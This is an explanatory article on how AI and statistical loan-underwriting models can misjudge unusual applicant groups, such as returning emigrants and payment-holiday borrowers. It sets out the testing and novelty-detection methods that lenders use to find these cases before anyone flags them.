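# Finding the Applicants an AI Underwriting Model Misjudges Before Anyone Has Flagged Them

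## Why an AI underwriting model can fail unusual applicants unnoticed

Underwriting is how a lender decides whether to grant a loan, how large to make it and what to charge. Staff once made these decisions by reading every file. Most large consumer lenders now rely on an underwriting model, a statistical or machine-learning program that estimates an applicant's chance of default. Default here means failing to repay as agreed within twelve months.

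A good model can forecast the number of defaults in a year's lending almost exactly and still be badly wrong about a few hundred people in unusual circumstances. The lender gives some of them loans they will struggle to repay and refuses others who would have repaid as reliably as its ordinary customers. Its usual accuracy reports show good results despite both kinds of mistake.

### How an application becomes a decision

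The application form gives the applicant's income, occupation, housing and the amount requested. The credit file, which a credit bureau compiles from lenders' reports, lists the applicant's accounts, balances and missed payments. Software turns both into fields, such as the number of open accounts, the months since the last missed payment or the years at the current address. The model uses only these fields, so nothing else about the applicant's life affects the result.

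That result is a predicted default rate. A prediction of 4% means that about four in every hundred people with similar fields should default. Developers fit the model to past loans whose outcomes they know. In logistic regression, the traditional method, each field adds to or subtracts from a total, θ, which is the logarithm of the odds of default. The predicted default rate is e^θ / (1 + e^θ). Newer methods combine the fields in more complicated ways, but lenders use the output in the same way. A commercial credit score is much the same quantity on another scale. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021), a study of US mortgage applicants, follows the industry's convention of writing the score as a constant plus a multiple of the predicted log odds.

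The lender then compares the prediction with a cutoff based on expected profit, and declines applicants whose predicted default rate is above it. In Blattner and Nelson's model of a lender, every loan brings in revenue and has a running cost, and each default causes a loss. If a loan of 100 earns 6 after costs and a default loses 60, expected profit is 6 minus 60 times the default rate, which reaches zero at 10%. The lender would then approve applicants with a predicted default rate of up to 10% and decline the rest.

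The system decides most applications automatically. It refers the rest to a human underwriter because they meet a condition staff set in advance, such as a prediction close to the cutoff or an income the applicant cannot document. An applicant whose situation nobody thought of meets no such condition, so the system decides the case in seconds without human review.

### Scoring models and language models

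"AI in lending" can mean the model that predicts the default rate or a language model that reads bank statements and drafts the credit memo, the written case for a loan. The European Banking Authority (2025) lists the two uses separately, as creditworthiness assessment and document summarising. The Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) adds agentic systems, which carry out sequences of tasks across a bank's software with little human intervention.

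In *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, her 2023 testimony to a US Senate committee, Melissa Koide, head of the research group FinRegLab, said that lenders tend to build scoring models with more carefully curated data, simpler designs and more extensive validation than models for some other purposes. Developers also give scoring models a definite target, some measure of default, so their errors can in principle be measured, unlike those in a memo.

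Despite the many surveys, it is hard to tell how widely lenders use each kind in 2026. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Among fintechs, 76% used classical machine learning and 69% used generative AI. Among traditional institutions, the shares were 73% and 75%. These figures cover every purpose from payments to insurance, and the centre warns that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to respond. Four of the five most common uses were back-office functions. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, made up only 17% of AI uses.

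Evidence on how banks use AI in credit decisions conflicts. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (IT-Online, 2026) reports on a survey by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, 299 of whose banks used some kind of AI in credit and risk decisions. About 82% reported using generative AI in decision-making, and 41% reported using agentic AI. But the American Bankers Association found that generative AI was at an early stage and tightly controlled, and that banks preferred to use it for document review and research rather than autonomous decisions (*ABA survey*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Two of the first survey's three sponsors sell AI software, and "decision-making" could include a summary that a loan officer reads before deciding. The safest reading is that scoring models are established and that language models mostly support the decision rather than make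 it, at least officially.

An AI tool can start to influence credit decisions without anyone deciding that it should. The Legal 500 describes a bank that buys a tool to enter figures from financial statements. The tool starts to warn about loan conditions, then drafts memo language, and in time risk ratings follow its output, although nobody has updated the credit policy or the list of models that need validation. In consumer lending, the influence is probably more direct, through a data field that the tool fills in. If a language model reads a payslip and mistakes a one-off bonus for salary, the scoring model receives an income that is wrong but looks ordinary.

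### What makes an edge case hidden

A hidden edge case is an applicant situation that the model misjudges and that no rule, flag or report yet singles out. The definition concerns situations because one surprising outcome proves nothing: if a hundred people each have a 4% prediction, about four of them should default. The model misjudges a situation when the people who share it default at a rate well away from the one it predicts for them. (The Bank of England uses similar words differently. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium Minutes* of October 2025, "edge use cases" are high-value applications of AI whose complexity brings new risks. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter of April 2026, speaks of AI "edge cases" as adoption moves into uses such as credit risk assessment.)

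The most familiar cause is that similar applicants are rare in the training data. For example, a city lender's data may include only a dozen fishing crew members who are paid a share of each catch, too few for a model to learn how income that swings from month to month relates to repayment. The model then bases its prediction on whichever larger groups the applicant resembles on paper, perhaps people in insecure casual work.

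A field can also mean something different for one kind of person. Less than a year at an address often goes with unsettled finances, and a model may rightly treat it as a mild warning. For a serving soldier, it usually means the army has posted the family somewhere new. The recorded value is accurate, but its usual connection with default does not hold for soldiers. Adding more soldiers to the training data would help only if some field or combination of fields lets the model distinguish them from other applicants.

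Sometimes the deciding fact isn't in any field of the application form. A trainee doctor may have signed a contract for a much better-paid post starting next month, but the form shows only a trainee's income. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard illustration in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula predicts with high confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should set the formula aside, and no refinement using its existing inputs would have corrected the prediction. Meehl treated such cases as exceptions, and argued that formulas generally do at least as well as expert judgement.

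His book also quotes another psychologist, Gordon Allport, who objected that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Similarly, loan applicants with the same data in every field may default at 15% overall, as the model predicts, while a smaller group of them, identifiable by a further fact, defaults at 6%. The lender can act on this difference only if it can learn that fact.

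### Ranking, calibration and thin credit files

Lenders judge a model mainly by two measures. The first is ranking accuracy, usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots the share of good borrowers approved against the share of defaulters approved at every possible cutoff.

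AUC depends only on how the model ranks borrowers. If accurate predictions were all halved, AUC would stay the same, but the lender would expect half as many defaults as it will get. The second measure, calibration, would reveal this error because it compares predicted default rates with actual ones, overall or within a group. If the model predicts 4% for a set of borrowers, about 4% of them should default. A model can do well on either measure and poorly on the other.

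Blattner and Nelson used AUC to test whether credit scores are equally informative about everyone. They used a panel of credit reports on 50 million anonymised Americans and a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0. Because nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have kept up with a mortgage, they checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as cards and car loans, in the following 24 months. The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

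Thin credit files, those with few accounts or a short history, were part of the reason the score was less accurate for minority applicants. AUC rose from 0.72 among people with one or two accounts to 0.85 among those with ten to fourteen, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. The score was also less informative for people with a record of past default, with an AUC of 0.72 for files with a severe default compared with 0.82 for clean files.

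Blattner and Nelson tested whether a better model would narrow the gap between groups. They trained logistic regressions and two machine-learning methods on about 365,000 applications, giving the machine-learning methods 219 credit-report variables. They then fitted a separate model for each group and, in another test, gave the smaller group more weight in training. Neither step made much difference to the gap. Differences in what the files contained accounted for 46% to 53% of it. The rest was concentrated among people with clean files, whose first default is hard to predict. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary bureaus often lack, did not narrow the gap either.

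These results come from American mortgage applicants between 2009 and 2017, and the researchers had to infer both minority status and rejections. The results are good evidence that reworking the same credit-file data is a weak remedy when the file contains too little information, but they don't rule out that richer data, such as bank transactions, would help. Koide estimated that about 20% of US adults have too little credit history for the most widely used scores.

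Noise of this kind causes calibration errors that are easy to miss. Suppose that within some group the noise in the score varies as much as the applicants' true risk does. The best estimate of a member's risk, on the log-odds scale, is then halfway between the risk the score indicates and the group's average. Other things being equal, a lender that reads everyone's score in the same way will be too harsh on members with poor scores, who are safer than they look, and too lenient on those with good scores, who are riskier than they look. These errors can cancel out in the group's average.

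Any lender can identify thin credit files by counting accounts, and most do, but hidden edge cases are likely to be found among them. With only two or three entries, a model has little information to distinguish a nineteen-year-old from a fifty-year-old who has just returned from ten years abroad.

### An invented lender with two hidden groups

An example with an invented lender and two invented groups of applicants illustrates the scale of the difficulty. The lender receives 100,000 applications a year and approves 60,000, with a cutoff of 10%. About 3,000 of the approved borrowers (5%) default.

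Returning emigrants are creditworthy people whose domestic credit files went dormant while they lived abroad. They submit 1,000 applications a year, and their true default rate is 6%, well below the cutoff. The model overstates their risk because a lack of recent accounts usually indicates higher risk and because their years of repayment in another country aren't recorded in any field. It puts 800 of them above the cutoff.

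Payment-holiday borrowers have misleadingly good credit scores because earlier lenders let them pause payments and did not report the paused payments as missed. The group is invented, but lenders in several countries did offer such pauses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Blattner and Nelson cite work by Cherry and colleagues (2021), who found more of this relief among low-income borrowers and in areas with larger minority populations, which suggests that credit files understate default more for some groups than for others. The invented lender approves 600 payment-holiday borrowers a year. Its model predicts a 4% default rate for them, but the true rate is 10%.

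| Group | Applicants | Predicted default rate | True default rate | Defaults predicted | Defaults at the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning emigrants, approved | 200 | 8% | 6% | 16 | 12 |
| Returning emigrants, declined | 800 | 15.5% | 6% | 124 | 48, had they received loans |
| Payment-holiday borrowers, approved | 600 | 4% | 10% | 24 | 60 |

Of the 800 emigrants refused, 752 would have repaid. The lender lost their business, and they went without a loan or paid more for one elsewhere. Among the payment-holiday borrowers, 36 more defaulted than the lender had priced for, leaving that many more households than expected in trouble with a debt.

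### Why nobody notices

If the model is right about everyone else, the lender's annual report to managers shows 2,968 predicted defaults among the 60,000 loans and 3,000 actual ones. Chance alone typically moves such a total by one standard deviation, which for n loans with default rate p is the square root of n × p × (1 − p), or 53 defaults for this portfolio. The 36 extra defaults among payment-holiday borrowers are about two thirds of that, and the emigrants' four fewer defaults than predicted reduce the overall gap to 32, which no analyst would investigate.

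Calibration reports usually also sort loans into bands by predicted default rate, but each band's result is still an average. Suppose 15,000 of the loans have predictions around 4%. The lender expects 600 defaults in that band and gets 636, which is one and a half standard deviations above the expected number. About one in ten perfectly calibrated bands would be that far off by chance.

AUC changes even less. The payment-holiday borrowers account for 60 of the 3,000 defaulters, so those 60 appear in 2% of the defaulter-repayer pairs that AUC is calculated from. If the model orders 75% of the other pairs correctly but only half of the pairs that include those 60, AUC drops from 0.75 to 0.745. The 800 declined emigrants do not enter the calculation.

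Within the group of 600 loans, at a predicted default rate of 4%, the standard deviation is 4.8 defaults. An excess of 36 defaults is therefore 7.5 standard deviations, far more than chance would produce, but only someone who has already grouped these loans would see it.

Even an analyst who guessed exactly the right group may have too few cases to confirm the model's error. Among the 200 approved emigrants, the model predicts 16 defaults and 12 occur. That gap is about one standard deviation (3.8 defaults), which gives the analyst no good reason to think it is real. For the difference between the predicted default rate of 8% and the actual rate of 6% to reach two standard deviations, the lender would need roughly 740 approved emigrants, which would take more than three and a half years at 200 a year.

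The lender also learns outcomes late. A borrower may default in the third month, but the lender cannot count a loan as repaid on time until twelve months have passed, so it has full results for one calendar year's loans only at the end of the next. By then it has approved another 600 payment-holiday borrowers on the same mistaken prediction, and the mix of applicants may have changed.

Unlike the first two obstacles, the third remains however long the lender waits. A lender observes repayment only for the applicants it approves, which is known as the selective labels problem. The invented lender never learns whether 40,000 of its 100,000 applicants would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson note that lenders often respond by measuring the model only on approved applicants, and warn that the result may not hold for all applicants because lenders do not approve at random. In the invented example,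 the only emigrants with outcomes are the 200 whom the model rated safest. Its error is two percentage points for them and nine and a half for the 800 without outcomes.

Retraining on the lender's own records helps little. The new model learns from the same 200 people, one in every 300 approved borrowers, while the lender keeps refusing most other emigrants and so gets no repayment data from them. People who cannot borrow also build less of the credit history they need to borrow later, a persistence Blattner and Nelson call "credit score hysteresis". To break this cycle, the lender needs information from outside its own approvals, such as how declined applicants handled other debts, or a few loans made to learn whether such applicants repay.

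The two invented groups therefore require different kinds of search. Every payment-holiday borrower has a loan and will eventually have a recorded outcome, and their older credit entries may still show a balance that stayed the same for months with no missed payment. An analyst who sorts the repayment records by that pattern will find 60 defaults where the model predicted 24. Sorting repayment records won't reveal the model's mistakes about the emigrants, because the 752 who would have repaid never received loans.

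## Listing unusual situations and testing them before launch

A lender can start looking for hidden edge cases before it makes any loans with a new model, because the first stage needs no repayment data. Staff write down who the model is for, list people whose recorded details would cause the model to misjudge them, and run invented applications through it. The errors they find are only suspected, but the list can include people like the returning emigrants, most of whom never appear in the lender's repayment records.

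### Writing down whom the model is for

A scope statement describes the applicants a model was built on, the outcome it predicts and the applicants it should not score. Rida (2019), in *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring*, gives one for a car-loan model developed with an unnamed bank's data. All the applicants in the data scored above 660 on FICO 8 Auto, a credit score for car lending. Rida therefore limits the model to that range, and to use when a loan is granted rather than in managing accounts later. The model predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 60 days behind within 18 months, whereas the invented lender wants to predict default within twelve months.

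Rida also warns that the model's output can rank applicants but is not a probability of default. Defaults are rare, so developers often give them extra weight in training. Suppose 5% of borrowers default and the weights make defaulters and repayers count equally. Each defaulter then counts as much as 19 repayers, which multiplies the predicted odds of default by 19, so an applicant whose true default rate is 5% gets a prediction of 50%. A lender that applied a 10% cutoff to these numbers would decline everyone with a true rate above about 0.6%.

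A scope statement should also list the kinds of records applicants are expected to have. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, point out that credit-scoring research developed around applicants with a bureau file, payslips and bank statements, which many adults in sub-Saharan Africa lack. Their own East African data record whether a person has a bank account, not whether they repaid a loan. They openly use account ownership as a stand-in for repayment, but a lender that missed this would mistake a forecast of account ownership for a forecast of default.

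FICO scores a credit file only if it meets minimum criteria. According to FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, the file must include an account opened at least six months ago and one that a lender has updated in the past six months, and must not indicate that the person has died. FICO warns that scoring people on too little data could lead lenders to give some less credit than they merit and others loans too large for them.

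These criteria establish that a file contains data, but the data may cover little of the applicant's recent life. According to myFICO's *What are the minimum requirements for a FICO® Score?*, one account or several can satisfy them. Someone back from eight years abroad could therefore qualify within two months, because an old card that stayed open would meet the age condition and a new card would meet the recency condition. The file would contain nothing about the years between.

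Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from American lenders, has a broader exclusion in Desktop Underwriter (DU), its program for assessing them. DU returns an "Out of Scope" result when it cannot assess the kind of loan or borrower entered, according to the guide text reproduced in Homebuyer.com's *Fannie Mae Guidelines*. The lender must then underwrite the mortgage manually. The text is dated April 2009, and Fannie Mae dates each topic in its guide by its latest amendment, so the wording appears not to have changed in 17 years.

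DU can return this result only for circumstances its developers planned for, so lenders remain partly responsible. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021) requires lenders to look for derogatory or contradictory information that DU did not analyse, and to act on it if it would justify a different decision.

Scope rules can go wrong. Virginia Housing (2021), a state housing agency, reported that DU had been returning "Out of Scope" in error for one of its loan programmes. Applications with that result must be underwritten manually, which the programme did not allow, so under the rules an affected application could not proceed until Fannie Mae corrected the software.

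The rules change too. Until November 2025, DU assessed only borrowers whose credit score from an outside company met a minimum. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* announced that a threshold based on its own risk assessment would replace that minimum. Fannie Mae (2026) then modified its minimum risk standards for applications created from 27 June 2026, and expected moderately fewer approvals. The same application could have failed in October 2025, passed in December and failed again in July 2026. Testers need to record which version of the rules they used, or they may mistake a policy change for a fault in the model.

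### Questioning each field

Scope rules mostly catch applicants whose data are missing or out of range. Staff can find applicants whose data look normal but lead to wrong predictions by going through the model's inputs one at a time. For each field, they write down what must be true of an applicant for the value to mean what it usually means, then list the kinds of people for whom it is false.

Take "months since last credit activity", which counts the time since any lender last reported the applicant borrowing or repaying. Suppose that in the invented lender's training data, long gaps went with more defaults, perhaps because many of the people with gaps had been refused credit elsewhere. For a gap to be a warning sign, several things must be true:

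- The applicant was in the country and could have borrowed there. This is false for returning emigrants, and for diplomats and aid workers on long postings.
- Any borrowing would have reached this bureau. A person who borrowed from an employer, or from a small lender that does not report, may have repaid on time every month.
- The bureau has matched the applicant to their whole record. Someone who changed their name on marriage may have years of repayments under the old one.
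- A person who does not borrow has probably had difficulty borrowing. A retired couple who paid off their mortgage and live on savings may simply have no use for credit.

Staff can write the first line just by asking where a person with no recent credit activity might have been, even if nobody at the lender has ever met a returning emigrant.

For each group, staff then note whether the model probably overestimates or underestimates their risk, and whether any recorded field separates them from others with the same value. Emigrants who repaid loans abroad are probably safer than the gap suggests, and a foreign previous address might identify them if the lender stores it. People recently released from prison may have the same gap, but staff may have no good basis for guessing the direction of any error, in which case they should record that they don't know.

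The same exercise leads to the payment-holiday borrowers through a different field, and to several groups that the invented lender had not considered:

| Field | What must be true | Someone for whom it is false | Suspected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months since last missed payment | Lenders report every unpaid instalment as missed | A payment-holiday borrower | Risk understated |
| Income on latest payslip | The latest month is typical | A hotel worker applying in high season | Risk understated |
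| Number of open accounts | People who manage credit have accounts in their own name | A widow whose husband held all the accounts | Risk overstated |
| Share of card limit in use | The balance is debt carried from month to month | A contractor who charges business costs to a card and pays in full | Risk overstated |
| Years with current employer | A recent start date means a new job | An employee whose firm changed its legal name after a merger | Risk overstated |

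When a model has 200 inputs, it's more efficient to group them by the record they come from than to discuss each one separately. Counts of missed payments over six, twelve and twenty-four months, for example, all come from the same reports, so they depend on the same assumptions. Reviewers can then spend their time on the few fields whose meaning differs.

### Notes, disputes and complaints

Human underwriters regularly meet applicants whose forms give the wrong impression, and they often explain why in free-text notes. Searching old notes for phrases such as "explained by" or "despite" can turn up situations that no data field captures. Cases where underwriters overrode the previous model can reveal such situations too, and overrides can later serve as a warning signal for the live model. Neither source includes applications that the old system decided without human review.

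Credit-file disputes point to a different problem, in which the record itself is wrong. FICO advises people who shared an account with someone reported as deceased to check that their own report is not affected. If a widow's file is wrongly marked as deceased too, it could fail the minimum criteria for a score despite her spotless history. A lender's software might then treat her as someone who had never borrowed.

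Bureaus can also mix the records of two people. Fannie Mae gives the example of a father and son with the same name, where the son's disputed account appears in the father's credit report. In another Fannie Mae example, the disputed account is the borrower's own mortgage, with a payment 60 days late, and the lender may not rely on an approval that left that account out. The list of situations should include both, because a model that ignored every disputed account would stop penalizing the father for his son's account but would also overlook the borrower's late payment.

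Complaints mainly come from people who know something went wrong. An emigrant declined for "insufficient recent credit history" may accept the reason, since it is literally true. Payment-holiday borrowers are even less likely to complain, because the lender approved them. Debt advisers meet borrowers after a loan has become unaffordable, so they may be able to name situations that wouldn't appear in complaints or underwriters' notes.

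### Estimating what the list leaves out

A lender can't tell from the length of its list how many situations are missing. It can make a rough estimate with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Two teams make lists without consulting each other, and the lender bases the estimate on how many situations appear on both.

Suppose one team lists 40 situations and the other lists 30, with 20 in common. The larger list contains 20 of the other team's 30, or two thirds. If that team found two thirds of all situations, as it did of the other team's, then its 40 situations are two thirds of about 60. In general:

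estimated total = (length of list A × length of list B) / number in common = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the teams named 50 different situations (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 remain unlisted. This estimate is imprecise because the lists are short. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 5, so the total could be anywhere from 50 to about 70, and the number unlisted anywhere from 0 to about 20.

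The calculation assumes that a situation's presence on one list makes it no more likely to appear on the other. But the teams are likely to share blind spots. If everyone comes from the same head office, both teams will think of the self-employed, and both may miss people who live on boats. Obvious situations then increase the overlap, while those that nobody at the lender would think of don't affect the calculation. Suppose there are 90 situations, including 30 that neither team could have named. The lists could still have 40 and 30 entries with 20 in common. The estimate would be 60, as before, but 40 situations would be missing from the lists instead of 10.

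The estimate is therefore better treated as a minimum, provided the teams worked separately. If they divided the subject between them, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. To reduce shared blind spots, the lender can recruit people with different experience, such as data analysts for one team and branch staff and debt advisers for the other.

Matching the entries also requires judgement. One team might write "lived abroad" and the other "returned from an overseas army posting". If a stricter reading reduced the matches from 20 to 15, the estimated total would rise to 80. The lender should settle how broad an entry may be before anyone compares the lists. The method also counts situations rather than people, so a situation missing from the lists could affect five applicants a year or a thousand.

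### Testing the model with constructed applications

A constructed application is invented, usually by copying a real application and changing some values. The tester runs the original and the copy through the model and compares the predictions. Because the two applications are otherwise identical, any difference in the predictions must come from the changed values.

Some changes to an application should not alter the model's prediction because they have nothing to do with repayment, such as reordering the accounts in a credit file or writing an employer's name in capitals. Duplicate entries are a more realistic test. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-09, Erroneous Credit Report Data* (2015) explains that a public record, such as a bankruptcy, may appear three times in a merged report, once from each bureau, without affecting the risk analysis by DU, Fannie Mae's underwriting software. A lender with its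 own software can add two copies of a bankruptcy to a constructed file and check that the prediction stays the same. The tester should report the largest change and the number of applications that crossed the cutoff, because the average change can be near zero even when a few errors are large.

Other changes should move the prediction in a known direction. An extra missed payment should not lower the predicted default rate, and a higher verified income, with everything else fixed, should not raise it. Staff need to agree on the direction before seeing the result. Some changes have no obvious direction. For example, a new account might mean the applicant is short of money or that another lender trusts them. Developers can force some models to respect a chosen direction, but passing the test then shows only that the restriction works.

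Tests that change one field at a time can miss the returning emigrants. Suppose the invented lender starts with an applicant whose predicted default rate is 5%. Lengthening the gap in credit activity to five years raises it to 9%, and so does reducing the number of open accounts from six to one. Either change alone leaves the applicant below the 10% cutoff, but a returning emigrant typically has both features. In a logistic regression, each change multiplies the odds of default by about 1.88, so together they multiply the odds by 3.53 and raise the prediction to 15.7%, and the lender would decline the applicant. Testers can use the list of situations to choose which fields to change together, since 200 fields form 19,900 possible pairs.

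Tests should reproduce the patterns in which values really go missing. If the bureau cannot find an applicant, all the bureau fields are blank, not just one or two at random. Rida's model uses XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. When a tree reaches a question about a blank field, it sends the application down a default branch. Rida found that this worked better than filling in the blanks, and states that it assumes a missing value carries no information beyond the fact that it is missing.

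That assumption can fail because fields are blank for different reasons. Fannie Mae's *B3-5.4-01, Eligibility Requirements for Loans with Nontraditional Credit* (2024) has separate provisions for a borrower with too little credit history for a score and one whose credit information is frozen at a bureau. Freddie Mac, the other large buyer of American mortgages, has a separate message for a credit request that timed out, with an instruction to resubmit it. A tester can create four copies of an application: one for a person who has never borrowed, one with a frozen file, one that the bureau failed to match and one with a timed-out request. If the software turns all four into the same row of blanks, the model cannot distinguish a technical fault from a lack of credit history.

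Implausible combinations test the checks around the model as well as the model itself. An account that closed before it opened is impossible, so the system should hold the application until the dates are corrected. A 24-year-old with a 20-year-old account may have been confused with a parent of the same name, or the parent may have added the child to a card, as some lenders allow. The system should flag that application for review without treating the account as an error. A novelty score can find many rare combinations, but it doesn't separate the impossible ones from the merely unusual.

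A warning helps only if it changes how the application is handled. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) describes "potential red flag" messages about things such as unusually frequent resubmissions. These messages do not affect DU's recommendation, and their absence does not mean that Fannie Mae accepts the data. The test should therefore continue to the final decision, to check whether anyone reads the warning or the system approves the application regardless.

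Research on deliberate manipulation gives a reason to use several kinds of test. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) used data from Lending Club, an American lending platform, to study applicants who alter their details to get a better decision. They tested a logistic regression and two kinds of neural network, changing only fields an applicant could alter. Some of their methods calculated which small changes would move the prediction most, while another corrupted values with random noise.

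Training a model on one kind of altered application made it much more robust to that kind. The protection carried over well between the calculated methods but only weakly to random noise, and training on a mix of alterations gave the most balanced results. Honest applicants with unusual lives are a different problem, but the finding suggests that a lender shouldn't assume a model that handles one kind of input change will handle another. The lender also shouldn't aim for a model that barely reacts to changes, because some changes, such as a recent missed payment, should affect the decision.

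### Language models given loan files

When a language model only extracts information, a tester can write a document for which the correct answer is known. For example, the tester can write a payslip with a salary of 3,000 and a one-off bonus of 2,000, and check whether the income field receives 3,000 or 5,000. The tester can then vary the layout, the language and the name of the bonus. The tester should also run the resulting application through the scoring model, because an extraction error matters most when it moves someone across the cutoff.

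Paired tests work even when there is no known correct answer to check a recommendation to approve or decline against. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues gave language models real American mortgage applications and varied the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. On average, Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher than white applicants for the same chance of approval, and about 30 points higher for the same interest rate. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest-rate gap.

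Those models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to the models a lender would install in 2026. A tester could easily reuse the design by replacing race with a sentence about five years of work in Canada, or with a letter confirming a payment holiday, and seeing how the recommendation changes. The remedy is harder to transfer, because the researchers wrote an instruction about a bias they already knew they wanted to prevent, and a lender can't write a specific instruction about a situation no one has thought of.

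Language models can also give different answers to the same file, so one run of each version isn't enough to compare them. Suppose a model recommends approval in 18 of 20 runs for the original file and 14 of 20 for the altered one. The gap is 20 percentage points, but its standard error is about 12, so chance could plausibly explain it. With 100 runs of each file and the same approval rates, the standard error falls to about 5.5 points and chance is an unlikely explanation. That result still applies to only one applicant's file, so the tester needs to repeat the comparison on many others.

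### What a constructed applicant cannot show

An invented applicant never repays or defaults, so testing one shows how the model treats such a file but not whether its prediction is wrong. In the emigrant example, the two changes raise the predicted default rate from 5% to 15.7%. If people with these records do default at 15%, declining them is consistent with the lender's policy. We know the emigrants' true rate is 6% only because the example is invented. A real lender would only suspect that the prediction is too high, on the grounds that years of reliable repayment abroad should count for something.

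Agreement with experienced underwriters doesn't show that a model judges applicants correctly either. If lenders have long refused a creditworthy group by mistake, a model that refuses the same people will agree with them almost perfectly. Bowen and colleagues found that the language models' recommendations correlated strongly with real lenders' decisions, but that correlation can't rule out shared mistakes.

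The lender can still decide which suspicions to investigate first by counting how many past applications, including declined ones, match each situation, and how many of those the model would place on the wrong side of the cutoff if the suspicion were correct. It should also note what evidence could settle each case. Its own repayment records could do so for the payment-holiday borrowers, but for the emigrants it declines, it would need outcomes from outside its normal approvals.

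## Measuring how unfamiliar an application is

Constructed applications can test only situations that someone has already thought of. When a real application arrives, a lender can also compare it with past data, without knowing whether the applicant will repay and without anyone having identified the applicant's situation beforehand. This comparison produces a novelty score, which measures how much the application differs from the training data. Two related techniques, model disagreement and conformal prediction, measure how uncertain the model's prediction is.

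### Distance from past borrowers

The simplest novelty score is the distance from the average past borrower. Checking each field separately would miss applicants whose values are all ordinary but rarely occur together. The Mahalanobis distance, D, allows for how fields usually vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the applicant's values, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each field varies and how closely each pair moves together. With two fields, measured in standard deviations from their averages (z₁ and z₂) and with correlation ρ, the formula becomes:

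D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the invented lender's past borrowers opened their first account 12 years ago on average, with a standard deviation of 6 years, and have had an account in use for 11 years on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation is 0.8, because people who started borrowing earlier have usually borrowed for longer. A returning emigrant opened her first account 18 years ago, used credit for six years and then spent twelve abroad. She is one standard deviation above average on the first field and one below on the second. Neither value is unusual, since about one borrower in six is at least as far from the average in the same direction. But her D² is (1 + 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 10. A borrower who also started 18 years ago but has had an account in use for 16 years has a D² of (1 − 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 1.1. If both fields follow a bell curve, about 57% of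 borrowers have a D² above 1.1, and only 0.7% have one above 10.

Adding more fields can make the emigrant hard to detect again. With d normally distributed fields, D² averages d and has a standard deviation of √(2d). If the lender adds 198 unrelated fields on which she is typical, her expected D² is 208. Across all borrowers, D² averages 200 with a standard deviation of 20, so she no longer stands out.

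Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found the same problem in image classifiers. Keeping only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUC for separating new kinds of image from familiar ones by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the useful features differed from one kind of novelty to another, and choosing them requires examples of the novelty to be detected. A lender can reduce the problem by calculating separate scores for small sets of related fields, such as those on the length of credit history.

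The Mahalanobis distance also works poorly when borrowers form several clusters. If a lender has many students and many pensioners, an applicant halfway between them may be close to the overall average while resembling neither group. The nearest-neighbour method avoids this by measuring the distance to the k-th most similar past borrower. It first puts the fields on a common scale so that income in pounds doesn't dominate the distance.

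The choice of k determines how large a group must be before its members count as familiar. With k = 10, a returning emigrant may score as familiar because ten of the 200 approved last year have similar files. With k = 300, at least 100 of the neighbours must come from outside the group, so the distance increases.

The lender also has to decide which past records to compare new applications with. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a study of risk estimates under selective labels, uses 2012 data from Lending Club, where 53,367 of 390,644 applications became loans. A score based on all applications could rate a type of applicant as familiar even if the lender had always declined such people and never learned whether they would repay. Loans with known outcomes are therefore the better comparison. But the data give the amount requested for rejected applications, while for loans they can give a smaller amount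 set by the credit department. Such differences in record-keeping could give an ordinary applicant a high novelty score.

### Isolation forests and the loans behind a prediction

An isolation forest measures how quickly random splits separate one application from the rest. The program takes a random sample of past loans, picks a field and a value at random, and divides the sample in two at that value. It keeps dividing each part in the same way until the loans are alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth, and then builds more trees from new samples. An application far from the others usually ends up alone after a few splits, while one in a crowd takes many. *AICCE* (2026), a paper on automated compliance checking, gives the usual score:

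s = 2^(−E[ℓ] / c(n))

E[ℓ] is the average number of splits needed to isolate the application, and c(n) is the number expected for a typical case in a sample of n, so a typical case scores 0.5. *AICCE* uses 100 trees with 256 cases each, for which c(n) is about 10.2. An application isolated after an average of five splits scores 2^(−5/10.2), or 0.71.

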